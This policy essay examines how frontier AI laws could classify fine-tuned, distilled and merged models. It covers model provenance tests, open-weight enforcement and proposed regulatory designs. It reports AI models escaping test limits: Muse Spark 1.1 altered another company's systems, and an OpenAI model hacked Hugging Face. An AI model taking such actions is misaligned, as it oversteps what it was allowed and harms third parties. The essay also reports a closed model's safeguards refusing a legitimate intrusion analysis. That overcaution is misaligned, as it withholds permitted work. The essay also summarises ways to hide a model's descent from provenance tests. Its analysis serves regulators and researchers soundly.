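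When people can use a model only through a website or paid interface, an outside tester can rely only on its answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes, because any two good models agree on most correct answers. They select 40 questions from a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark. On each one, the base model confidently chooses the same wrong option whatever order the options come in, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. The tester then gives the suspect model these questions, with the options in several orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. The tester needs the base model's internal scores but only text from the suspect.

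Stemma was tested on 56 public models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs. Four rival tests detected between 7 and 19 per cent.

One of those rivals, described in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), did little better than chance in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The test searches for odd prompts that make the base model rate one word only slightly more likely than another, then checks whether the suspect model ranks the two words in the same order. In their own trial, Hu, Jiang and colleagues reported high detection rates and almost no false positives on five base models and about 700 derivatives.

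Prompt format accounts for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues prompted base models in plain text but many of the suspect models through chat templates. When they used plain text for every model, the best rival method caught 81.6 per cent of related pairs and Stemma 89.8 per cent. A regulator should therefore expect a test to do worse on models run differently from those in its original trial.

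The trial is also too small to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It had 672 unrelated pairs, so a rate of 1 per cent means six or seven mistakes, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean less than one.

Models can also give similar answers because they learned from similar data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 prompts to 32 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared the 20 tokens that two models ranked most likely to come next. The overlap averaged 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases, 0.22 between models with no documented relationship, and 0.48 between models that shared training data but no weights. The averages for fine-tuned models and for models with shared data come from only three pairs each, though models that other organisations had trained on the same data also resembled one another far more than unrelated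 models did. A threshold low enough to catch a typical fine-tune would also flag many of the models that shared only training data.

Wu and colleagues therefore treat their method as a way to narrow down the candidates. They tested it on five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Out of 33 candidates, the true base ranked first in one case and second in the other four, each time behind a close relative. Such a ranking gives an investigator a useful lead, but it can't settle a case in which the law covers only one of the top two candidates.

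### Traces of training order

Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test for descent. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has written over, leaving traces of the older text.) The tester takes a sample of the base model's training examples, measures how probable the suspect model considers each one, and checks whether the later examples tend to be more probable:

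*φ* = rank correlation between log *p*(example *i*) and the position of example *i* in training

Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. An unrelated model can reflect that order only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same documents, so the p-value is exact. The test therefore avoids TokenPrint's problem with shared data. The correlations are only 0.001 to 0.1, but they are unmistakable in a large enough sample.

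The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Some were averages of several fine-tunes. In all but six cases the p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower. The test still worked on a version of OLMo trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, though it took 256 million tokens of queries. It also suggested that the developer of a popular Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one named in its documentation.

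Testing from published text alone is much harder. The simpler method needs several hundred thousand tokens of text from the suspect model, even if nobody has modified it. Another method can work with a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the base model's training several times with the data in a different order. In small trials, this method stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

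The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training data in its original order, which most developers keep private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. A regulator could also ask the developer of a covered model to keep the full record and run the test when needed.

A positive result would not always mean that somebody copied weights. A student model trained on Model A's outputs also depends on A's training, so in principle it could pick up a faint trace of A's training order.

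### Several ancestors and the direction of descent

An investigator who doesn't know a model's ancestors might test every plausible candidate, but each test adds to the chance of a false match. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, testing a model against 50 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match about 40 per cent of the time.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test the candidates together. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's and check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, they add it to the set of likely ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat until no remaining candidate passes this check. With enough prompts, the final set should contain every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time.

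They tried this on 455 models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. When the pool held two true ancestors and 48 unrelated models, the set included both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The models came from chains up to three steps deep, but the deepest chains were too few to test.

The 95 per cent guarantee concerns the risk of missing an ancestor, but the risk of a false match matters more to an accused developer. Qiu and colleagues also drew the unrelated candidates at random, so most were probably easy to rule out. In a real investigation, the pool might include models that share training data with the suspect, and one of those could be mistaken for an ancestor.

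Most of these tests are also symmetric. They can show that two models are related but not which came first, or whether both descend from a third. These distinctions can decide whether a lineage rule covers a model, because a descendant of Model A is covered but an ancestor of A may not be.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the effects of fine-tuning to work out which of two models descends from the other. Fine-tuning a model on summaries, for example, makes it rate those summaries as more probable, and its descendants inherit some of the change. The tester measures how much each task's probabilities rise or fall from the first model to the second. The first model is probably the parent if only one task's probabilities have risen and the rest have hardly changed, but probably isn't if some have fallen.

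The method was tested on 25 family trees, each two or three generations deep, built from base models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. It identified 74 per cent of parents correctly when the tester had the actual fine-tuning examples, and 56 per cent with similar examples from the same source. Guessing would have got about 17 per cent right in most of the trees. These results depend on favourable conditions, since the tester had to know the original base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and no model could be missing from the tree. The method does not cover merged models. Release dates and dated copies of the weights may often be better evidence of which model is the parent.

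### Hiding a model's descent

Extensive further training and heavy pruning weaken the evidence of descent in a model's weights. Changing the architecture makes some weight tests impossible, and unfamiliar prompt formats weaken tests that compare models' answers.

Derivatives that are hard to recognise are often damaged. Three of the Pythia fine-tunes that Kuditipudi and colleagues found hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting text. Hu and colleagues found that the derivatives their test missed tended to do badly on general benchmarks. If hiding a model's ancestry usually ruined its abilities, regulators could worry less about the derivatives they miss.

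That may not hold for someone who hides a model's descent on purpose. Thakur and Khoury attacked their own test on a small network and brought the score down to the threshold while losing only 1.5 per cent of performance. Pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. Nobody knows how those figures would change for a large language model. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade Stemma. The published detection rates therefore mostly describe ordinary derivatives, and would probably be lower for developers trying to avoid a law.

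### How many flagged models are innocent

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations if few of the models it examines are real descendants. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 models descend from a covered model, and a test catches 95 per cent of descendants with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 descendants. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so about half of the flagged models are innocent. In general, if a share *π* of models are descendants, the test catches a share *s* of them and its false-positive rate is *f*:

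innocent share of flagged models = *f*(1 − *π*) / [*f*(1 − *π*) + *sπ*]

| Share that are descendants | Descendants caught | False-positive rate | Flagged models that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 51% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 87.8% (Stemma's trial) | 1% | 53% |
| 30% | 95% | 1% | 2% |

Hugging Face had more than 2.1 million public models in October 2025. If 1 per cent of them descended from covered models, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 21,000 models. The real share of descendants could be much higher if the law covered a popular base model, and a flag from the same test would then be far more likely to be correct.

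The calculation also changes if an investigator tests only models that are already under suspicion. If other evidence, such as a stray identifier in a company's software, makes descent as likely as not, a positive result from the 95 per cent test leaves only about a 1 per cent chance that the model is not a descendant.

A regulator could first run a cheap test of answers, then compare the weights of the flagged models. If the weight test had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would probably clear all 99 models in the first example that aren't descendants. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is plausible because shared training data can make unrelated models give similar answers but shouldn't affect the order of their hidden units.

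### What would count as legal proof

In the second row of the table, the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, but 9 per cent of flagged models are innocent. A p-value of 1 in 1,000 therefore does not mean there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer is innocent. A court would need to know how the model came under suspicion as well as the test result.

It would also need to know whether the law counts distillation as descent, since a weight test can't detect it. An expert would have to explain how the tester set the threshold, whether it suits the model's architecture, and whether a common ancestor could account for the match.

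Thakur and Khoury write that their score is "not a legal determination" and should be combined with release records and human review. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the only basis for enforcement.

Plant breeding offers a precedent for using this kind of evidence. Under the 1991 version of the UPOV Convention, an international treaty on plant varieties, a breeder's rights can extend to varieties "essentially derived" from the breeder's own. The new variety has to be mainly derived from the older one and keep its essential characteristics. DNA comparisons can help show the derivation. In some disputes, a close genetic match can shift the burden of proof to the second breeder, who then has to show that the variety was not essentially derived. Practice varies between countries, and a given level of genetic similarity means different things in different crops.

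A frontier AI law could borrow both parts of this approach. Requiring a model to keep its ancestor's important capabilities would exclude descendants that fine-tuning or pruning had made harmless. Shifting the burden of proof to developers makes sense because they are most likely to have the evidence. A company that trained its own model should have logs and copies of the weights from early in training, though a hobbyist who had deleted those files would have a harder time proving independent training. If half of the flagged models were not descendants, many developers would have to defend themselves needlessly, so the burden should shift only after a weight comparison or other strong evidence points to descent.

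Under a rule like this, the 0.927 correlation alone probably wouldn't have shifted the burden of proof to Huawei, but a match between hidden units could have. Huawei could then have answered with copies of Pangu's weights from the start of training. If someone could verify that the copies were genuine, they would show whether the model began with random numbers or with Qwen's weights.

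## Can an ancestry rule be enforced once the weights are public?

Proof that a model descends from Model A is useful only if a regulator can act on it. A regulator usually can if the model is closed, because one company controls every copy, but no one can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two strongest models, both closed. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis of US policy.

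The people who modify a model with public weights may be anonymous or live in countries with no frontier AI law. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on technology policy, says in its *Recommendations* that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, since removing it afterwards may be impossible. The agency uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time open models take to catch up with a new capability in closed models.

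### Covering every descendant, or none

Under the simplest ancestry rule, every descendant of a covered model is covered. If a ten-person firm downloads Model A and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP to process insurance claims, the firm takes on the duties of a frontier developer. The training costs about $10,000 at the price implied by SB 1047, which is $100 million for 10^26 FLOP.

If those duties resemble the EU's for top-tier models, the firm would have to test its model for dangerous capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested limits of $1,000 and three days per benchmark. At those limits, running ten benchmarks would cost as much as the training and take one skilled person 30 working days. The firm would still need a specialist to judge whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. It would also have to protect its weights from theft, which would achieve little because a thief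 could download Model A for free. Reporting incidents would be easier because the firm knows its customers. But the firm would have to repeat some of the work after each substantial update, and any customer that fine-tuned its model would have the same duties.

Someone who strips out Model A's safeguards and uploads the result under a pseudonym can ignore the law. The law would mainly burden people the regulator can identify, including those honest enough to name their base model.

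Exempting every descendant would spare the small firm, but it would also exempt the company that trained Model A further with 8×10^25 FLOP. That training would cost about $80 million at the same price, and the result might be considerably more capable than A. A company with that much to spend is easy to find and can afford to assess its model. A blanket exemption would also give developers near a threshold a reason to start from someone else's open weights.

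### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated derivatives

The Biden administration tried a limited exemption for published weights in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls and issued the rule, reasoned that no known open model had used that much compute, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

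Models derived from published weights were exempt too, unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two limits:

- 2.5×10^25 operations (the explanatory text in the same document says 2×10^25); or
- 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods.

If Model A were the best open model and matching it took 2×10^26 FLOP, the second limit would be 5×10^25 FLOP. The insurance firm's fine-tune would be exempt, but the version trained with another 8×10^25 FLOP would not. Its developer would need a licence to send the weights privately to one foreign data centre, but could publish them to the whole world without one. Controlling the private transfer more strictly makes sense only if the benefits of open publication are as large as the bureau thought.

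The rule was stricter about descendants of closed models. Foreign-made weights that were already controlled stayed controlled after fine-tuning or quantisation, whatever chips the developer used for the extra work. A strict lineage rule is more practical for closed models because their weights normally pass between companies that know each other.

The rule also treated some distilled models as descendants. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the compute used to generate that data counted toward the model's total. If the other model was closed, the compute used to train it also counted. Model A's student would have stayed well below 10^26 FLOP because A is open. If A had been closed, the student's total would have risen from 6×10^24 to more than 2×10^26 FLOP.

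Under the rule, each training operation also counted only once, even if a model descended from the same ancestor by two routes. This settles the question the European Commission left open about merging two fine-tunes of one base model.

Closed models weaker than the best open model needed no licence, because anyone who wanted to use such capabilities for harm could download the open model instead. The exemption would grow as open models improved, so a release in China could loosen American controls. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* describes a similar idea that surfaced in July 2026. The Washington Post, relying on one anonymous source, reported talk of using leading Chinese open models as a reference line. American models at or below that line might have a simpler release process.

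The Diffusion Rule was never tested in practice. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Some of the rule's text remained in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) after the announcement, although people often describe the rule as rescinded. On August 7, 2026, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained a section on the controlled model weights.

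### The dispute over Kimi K3

By July 2026 the bureau's assumption that open models were well behind looked doubtful. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less to use than comparable American models. It published the weights on July 27. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), US officials responded by accusing Moonshot of distillation, which it denied. They also floated a ban on using Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements, and a national emergency declaration that would limit commercial transactions involving the models.

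Much of the industry objected. OpenAI and Google added their names to an open letter warning against "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Anthropic, which did not sign, said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and action against distillation by Chinese companies.

On August 4 the White House discussed its voluntary review framework with leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the White House asked only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities to submit them before release, and exempted open models from US companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The framework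 is secret, so these accounts rely on people familiar with it.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reads the exemption as covering Chinese open models as well. Ramkumar's account is narrower, but the practical result is similar because only American companies with closed models are asked to submit anything under the framework.

MacCarthy mainly objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse the new model from the tests its predecessor would face. If anything, publication is a reason to test it more carefully beforehand, because Meta won't be able to withdraw the model.

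Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them.

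Just Security argues for testing all models alike, wherever they come from and whether or not their weights are public. A model would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before its developer could offer it on the US market. Just Security considers it feasible to test foreign open models, since China already screens models before their public release there and a US government institute has made a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

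This proposal doesn't require deciding which models are Chinese, but it still needs a rule about derivatives. If every fine-tune had to pass separately, the small insurance firm would be in the same position as under the strict lineage rule. If a pass for Kimi K3 covered every model made from it, a company could retrain the model heavily and sell the result without another test.

Four days before Kimi K3 came out, Lambert expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay the next generation of open models within six months. He argued that a ban would be futile unless China adopted it too, because criminals could easily get the weights from abroad while legitimate American companies lost access. He also argued that people overstate the safety of closed models, since outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos when only a few customers were supposed to have it.

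An incident at Hugging Face supports his view that open models help defenders. After an OpenAI model hacked the site during testing, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. The model's safeguards misclassified the request as a hacking attempt, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware instead. This is a good argument against banning such models, but it doesn't show that they should be exempt from testing, because GLM 5.2 would have been just as useful if someone had tested it first.

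Lambert and MacCarthy both oppose banning open models in general, but they disagree about how much the United States could achieve alone by banning a particular model that had failed its tests. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is weaker for a catastrophic risk, where one determined group with a copy may be enough to cause the harm. Both think that controlling the most dangerous open models ultimately requires agreement with other countries.

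### Rules about a developer's country or name

A ban on "Chinese models" is another kind of ancestry rule. It classifies a model by who made it, so it has to deal with derivatives as well.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows why a model's origin is hard to define. Its base came from Moonshot in China, but Cursor is American and reportedly contributed 85 per cent of the compute. Composer is Chinese if origin follows the base weights and American if it follows the most recent developer. But the second rule would also count a copy of Kimi K3 as American if an American had fine-tuned it for an afternoon. The reported White House exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies" has the same ambiguity. A legislator could require a minimum amount of additional training before a model's origin changed, but would have to choose a fixed figure or set the minimum relative to the compute used for the Chinese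 base, which the legislator would need to know.

Existing restrictions on DeepSeek mostly target the company's own service, so this question mostly doesn't arise. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Bans like these don't stop an American company from downloading DeepSeek's weights, retraining them and selling the result to private customers. Perplexity, an American search company, published a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025.

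A broader ban on AI "developed by DeepSeek" would be harder to interpret, because Perplexity developed the new version but most of what is in it came from DeepSeek. A legislature that wants to cover such models should say so, and should specify whether distilled models count. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, for example, started with other companies' weights but got much of their behaviour from R1.

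Whether to restrict models by ancestry should depend on the purpose of the restriction. If officials worry that a Chinese company will collect users' data, running the weights on an American server largely solves the problem, and ancestry hardly matters. If they worry about hidden flaws in the weights, an ancestry rule makes more sense, because fine-tuning may not remove those flaws. If they want to deny Chinese developers revenue, they should look at who gets paid, since a free download may not generate revenue for anyone.

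### Where enforcement can still act

A regulator has the most control before publication, when one developer holds the weights, but only if it can enforce rules against that developer. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights. That was long enough for American officials to begin testing the model, but they had no obvious way to stop a company in Beijing from uploading the weights.

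**Hosting platforms.** NTIA suggests that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. A platform such as Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy from a digital fingerprint of the file, but even a slight modification changes the fingerprint. To find modified versions, the platform would need a provenance test, which it is well placed to run because it has the weights of every public model it hosts. On a site that size, even an accurate test would wrongly flag many models, so the platform would need an appeals process. People could also move the files to a foreign site or exchange them directly.

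**Cloud providers.** MacCarthy argues that people who can't run a banned model themselves would have to rent computers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are subject to US law. The argument is more convincing for very large models. Even stored at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take ten chips with 140 gigabytes each. A smaller model distilled from it might run on a single machine at home.

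The Diffusion Rule would have given cloud providers a related role. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that if certain foreign-owned customers wanted to train a controlled model, the provider was supposed to ask whether they intended to export it. Asking that question is much easier than finding out which model a customer is running. Checking customers' files would expose confidential data to the provider, and a customer could rent from a foreign provider instead.

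A company that sells a product built on an open model is easy to identify and has money and customers to lose. A legislature could require it to disclose the base model and keep records of its changes, and could penalise it for lying. Cursor's case suggests this would often work, since the company knew exactly what it had used. Such a rule would cover the versions that most people use, but not private copies run by criminals.

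None of these measures can remove every copy of a dangerous model, but they can make copies harder to find and run. This would deter casual misusers more than well-funded attackers.

### Testing for the worst derivative

Since nobody can control all of an open model's descendants, a developer can instead try to find out before release how dangerous they could become. It takes the role of an attacker, modifies the model to make it as harmful as possible, and tests the result. In effect, it estimates

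*W*(*m*, *b*) = the greatest danger of any derivative of *m* that someone could make with budget *b*

and decides whether to publish *m* on that basis. The budget covers skill, data and compute.

OpenAI reported an experiment of this kind when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

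The modified model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classed as high risk in either field. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The experiment shows that testing an open model is useful even though its safeguards can be removed. OpenAI assumed they would be removed and measured the capabilities of a model trained for misuse. This also assessed the small derivatives collectively, because if a well-equipped team can't make the model dangerous, a ten-person firm fine-tuning it for insurance claims is unlikely to do so by accident. There is then less reason to make that firm run its own tests for weapons capabilities.

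But the result is only a lower bound on *W*, because someone else might find a better method. OpenAI's researchers had more expertise and compute than most attackers, which makes the estimate more reassuring, but they were limited to the training methods and tools of 2025. The weights will still be available when better ones exist. Developers can require a wide safety margin to allow for this, though nobody knows how wide it should be for a model that people may still be modifying in five years.

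A company that wants to publish a model also has a conflict of interest when it runs the test itself, since a weak attack makes the model look safe. A regulator could require an independent team to repeat the attack, or set a minimum compute budget for it. The budget would also show where the original assessment stops being informative. If the testers assumed that modifiers would use at most 10^24 FLOP, a regulator could infer little from their result about a company that uses 8×10^25.

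## How do the rules classify the same models, and can they be combined?

The firm that trained Model A further, with 8×10^25 FLOP, has a covered model under the EU's rules and would have had one under SB 1047. It is unclear whether it has one under California's current law. The rules also give different results for most of the other example models.

The table below applies six rules to all seven models. It assumes everyone knows each model's ancestry and that Model A cost more than $100 million to train. The RAISE Act column uses the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The SB 1047 column uses the figures in the final bill, although *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a state agency could have changed the compute figures starting in 2027. The last two rules are hypothetical. The capability test covers any model that scores at least as well as A,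 and the ancestry rule covers A by name and anything "derived from" it.

"Text unclear" means a court could reasonably decide either way. "Fact missing" means the rule is clear, but the answer depends on something the example doesn't specify.

| Model | SB 53 | EU rules | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | Capability test | Ancestry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
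| 1. Quantised copy | Probably | Yes | As A's derivative | Probably | Fact missing | Yes |
| 2. Small fine-tune | Text unclear | Yes | Text unclear | Text unclear | Fact missing | Yes |
| 3. Further-trained model | Text unclear | Yes | Yes | Text unclear | Fact missing | Yes |
| 4. Student | No | Fact missing | No | Fact missing | Fact missing | Text unclear |
| 5. Merge | Text unclear | Yes | Text unclear | Text unclear | Fact missing | Yes |
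| 6. Unrelated rival | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

### Where the answers differ

Model A is the only model that all six rules classify the same way. The rival's compute falls between the American and EU thresholds, and an ancestry rule can't cover it.

The rules disagree most about the student. Its own training is too small for SB 53, and SB 1047 had no rule for distilled models. In the EU, its classification depends on how much private text A generated for it, which is unknown. Under the original RAISE Act, the student's $8 million cost is above the $5 million minimum, so coverage depends on whether the student is smaller than A and similarly capable. The ancestry rule is unclear because "derived from" might or might not include distillation.

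The copy, the small fine-tune and the merge took almost no computation to make. The EU's rules cover them because the Commission counts the compute behind reused weights. SB 53's sentence on earlier models doesn't settle whether A's training counts when somebody else modifies A. The original RAISE Act leaves the same question open. According to the summary in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, the Act's definition mentions distilled models but no other kind of derivative. Neither law mentions quantisation, though a rounded copy is most naturally considered the same trained model.

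SB 1047 treated the quantised copy as a derivative for which A's developer was partly responsible. The small fine-tune, which cost about $10,000, falls into the bill's drafting gap. The merge is hard to classify because it is neither a copy nor a fine-tune of A.

A "yes" in the EU column doesn't always mean that someone has new duties. Under the one-third test, the firm that trained A further becomes a provider, but the people who made the copy, the small fine-tune and the merge normally don't.

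The table also changes if nobody knows which models were merged. The merged model's visible training compute is then close to zero, and only the capability test would give the same result as before. The further-trained model is harder to hide in the EU, because the firm's own 8×10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold even without counting A's compute.

### Regulating the developer instead

All six rules start by classifying a model, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would classify the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, a figure they offer only as an illustration, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

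Small models can be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A rule for large developers would have covered OpenAI regardless of the model's size.

Some risks also come from combining a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, even though the two are dangerous together.

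Their approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered company would report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether to train a new model or change an old one.

This would help with a kind of descent that no current law deals with. Suppose a covered model invents a more efficient architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train a new model below the compute threshold. The new model contains none of the old model's weights and may never have been trained on its outputs, but it wouldn't exist without the old model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such a model should count as covered, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed much of the idea. These questions don't matter under a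 developer-based rule as long as the same company made both models.

SB 53 does this in part. A developer owes the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model, so the uncertainty about A's derivatives remains.

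Revenue is also a poor measure of how advanced a company's AI work is. Levi and colleagues explain that New York's legislature had based its test on compute spending because most AI developers didn't yet have much revenue. The governor's amendments replaced it with California's revenue test. A lab with billions from investors but few customers can therefore count as small, while a company like Airbnb could count as large if a court decided that its fine-tuned chatbot was a frontier model.

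### Small firms with powerful derivatives

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had taken the other side three months earlier in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, which give their own views. They prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They think the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, and that the companies that make them vary considerably.

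They also defend training compute against the objection that reasoning models have made it less informative. They write that if two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one that took more compute to train will usually do better. This only partly answers the objection, since it is a general tendency, and o1-mini beat many frontier models because OpenAI had trained it in a new way.

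Model A's descendants are a better argument against a developer-based rule. At the price implied by SB 1047, the further-trained model cost about $80 million, the rival about $60 million, the student $8 million, and the other three very little. These projects all cost far less than $1 billion, so a developer-based rule would miss them unless the same companies spent heavily on other AI work, even though the further-trained model may be the most capable of the seven.

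Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the risks from those models. A second developer-based regime might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models, but they don't expect the number to stay manageable. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international coordination. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

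Once Model A's weights are public, more firms could build on it than regulators could manage. A developer-based law could still require A's developer to test for dangerous derivatives before release, but it would not cover a small firm that later made one.

A mixed trigger would narrow the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover developers that spend enough or have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A legislator could also cover any firm that uses at least 3×10^25 FLOP, SB 1047's figure, to train a covered model further. That would bring in the $80 million project and leave out the ten-person insurance firm. Applying this addition would again require knowing whether the base model was covered. The spending test would not require this, so it would still work on a large company with models of unknown origin, but not on an anonymous uploader.

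### Ancestry as a presumption

A law could instead treat descent from a covered model as evidence that a model is dangerous. Every descendant would then be covered unless its developer showed through testing that its capabilities fell below a set level.

The EU already does this for large modifications of top-tier models. To overturn such a presumption, a provider must give the European Commission arguments "manifestly calling into question" whether it holds. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

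A presumption would exempt descendants that are no longer powerful, such as a heavily pruned copy or a failed merge. It would also give developers a reason to run tests, because an untested descendant would stay covered. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties gives developers an incentive not to look for those properties.

The main cost is testing, which would fall on many small firms. Arnold and Bernardo list several ways to design an exemption. The developer, an outside tester, or the regulator could certify the model. The exemption could be automatic or require a review, and it could expire. A legislator might accept a signed statement for a fine-tune that used 10^22 FLOP, but require independent tests for one that used 8×10^25 FLOP.

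The test would have to measure the dangerous ability itself, with the model's safeguards removed, because a model fine-tuned for virology could fail a broad benchmark while becoming more dangerous. Testing mistakes would also matter more, because a faulty result like DeepSeek-R1's could overturn a correct presumption.

The presumption never applies to the rival or to a model whose ancestry is unknown. The law would therefore still need a compute or capability test for models without a known covered ancestor. In practice, the presumption would determine who has to test a model first, which would be the developer if the model has a covered ancestor on record and the regulator if it doesn't.

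### Lighter duties for models like an assessed one

Ancestry could also reduce what a developer has to do. If A's developer has already assessed A thoroughly, repeating the whole assessment for a quantised copy would waste money.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for top-tier models once contained such a rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, mainly on the code's third draft and used its term "safely derived models". A developer that made minor changes to a model it had already assessed could skip some or all of the assessment if the reasons for considering the original safe clearly still applied. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the code's third draft, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work on derived models.

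The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other working group chairs, instead refers to "similarly safe or safer models". It compares a new model with a "safe reference model" and doesn't require one to descend from the other.

The comparison covers one type of risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To qualify:

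- the developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen;
- the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- the developer must know of no difference between the models, for instance in their architecture or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

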